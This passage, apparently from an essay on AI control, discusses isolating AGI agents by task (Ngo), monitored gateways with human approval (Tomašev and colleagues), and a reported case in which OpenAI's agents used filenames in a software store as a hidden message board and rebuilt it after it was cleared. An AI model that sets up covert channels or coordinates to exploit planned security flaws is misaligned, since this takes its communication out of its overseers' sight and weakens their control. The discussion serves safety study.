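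### Keeping agents apart

Limiting contact would work against both hidden signals and open persuasion, if it could be done thoroughly. Ngo suggested dividing a large group of AGIs by task. The whole group might work out the physics of a new energy source in near isolation, smaller sets of copies might design power plants, and still smaller ones might run them. A small set should be easier to control than the whole group and might be almost as good at running one plant.

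Ngo saw that the full group could plan a security flaw in advance, and that its members could later remember and exploit it. He therefore proposed that the full group never learn much about human society, and that the smaller sets shut down without reporting back. The group would then also lose whatever the smaller sets had learned while working.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a less strict version, in which everything that enters or leaves the agents' environment passes through monitored gateways and a person approves important actions. They note that agents are useful only if they can affect the outside world, and that people may be unable to keep up with requests for approval. According to *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), the right degree of isolation will probably vary, and high-risk sectors might test agents in a sealed environment first.

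Agents may also find communication channels that nobody meant to provide. OpenAI's agents had no approved way to communicate during the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, so they used filenames in an internal software store as a message board. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again.
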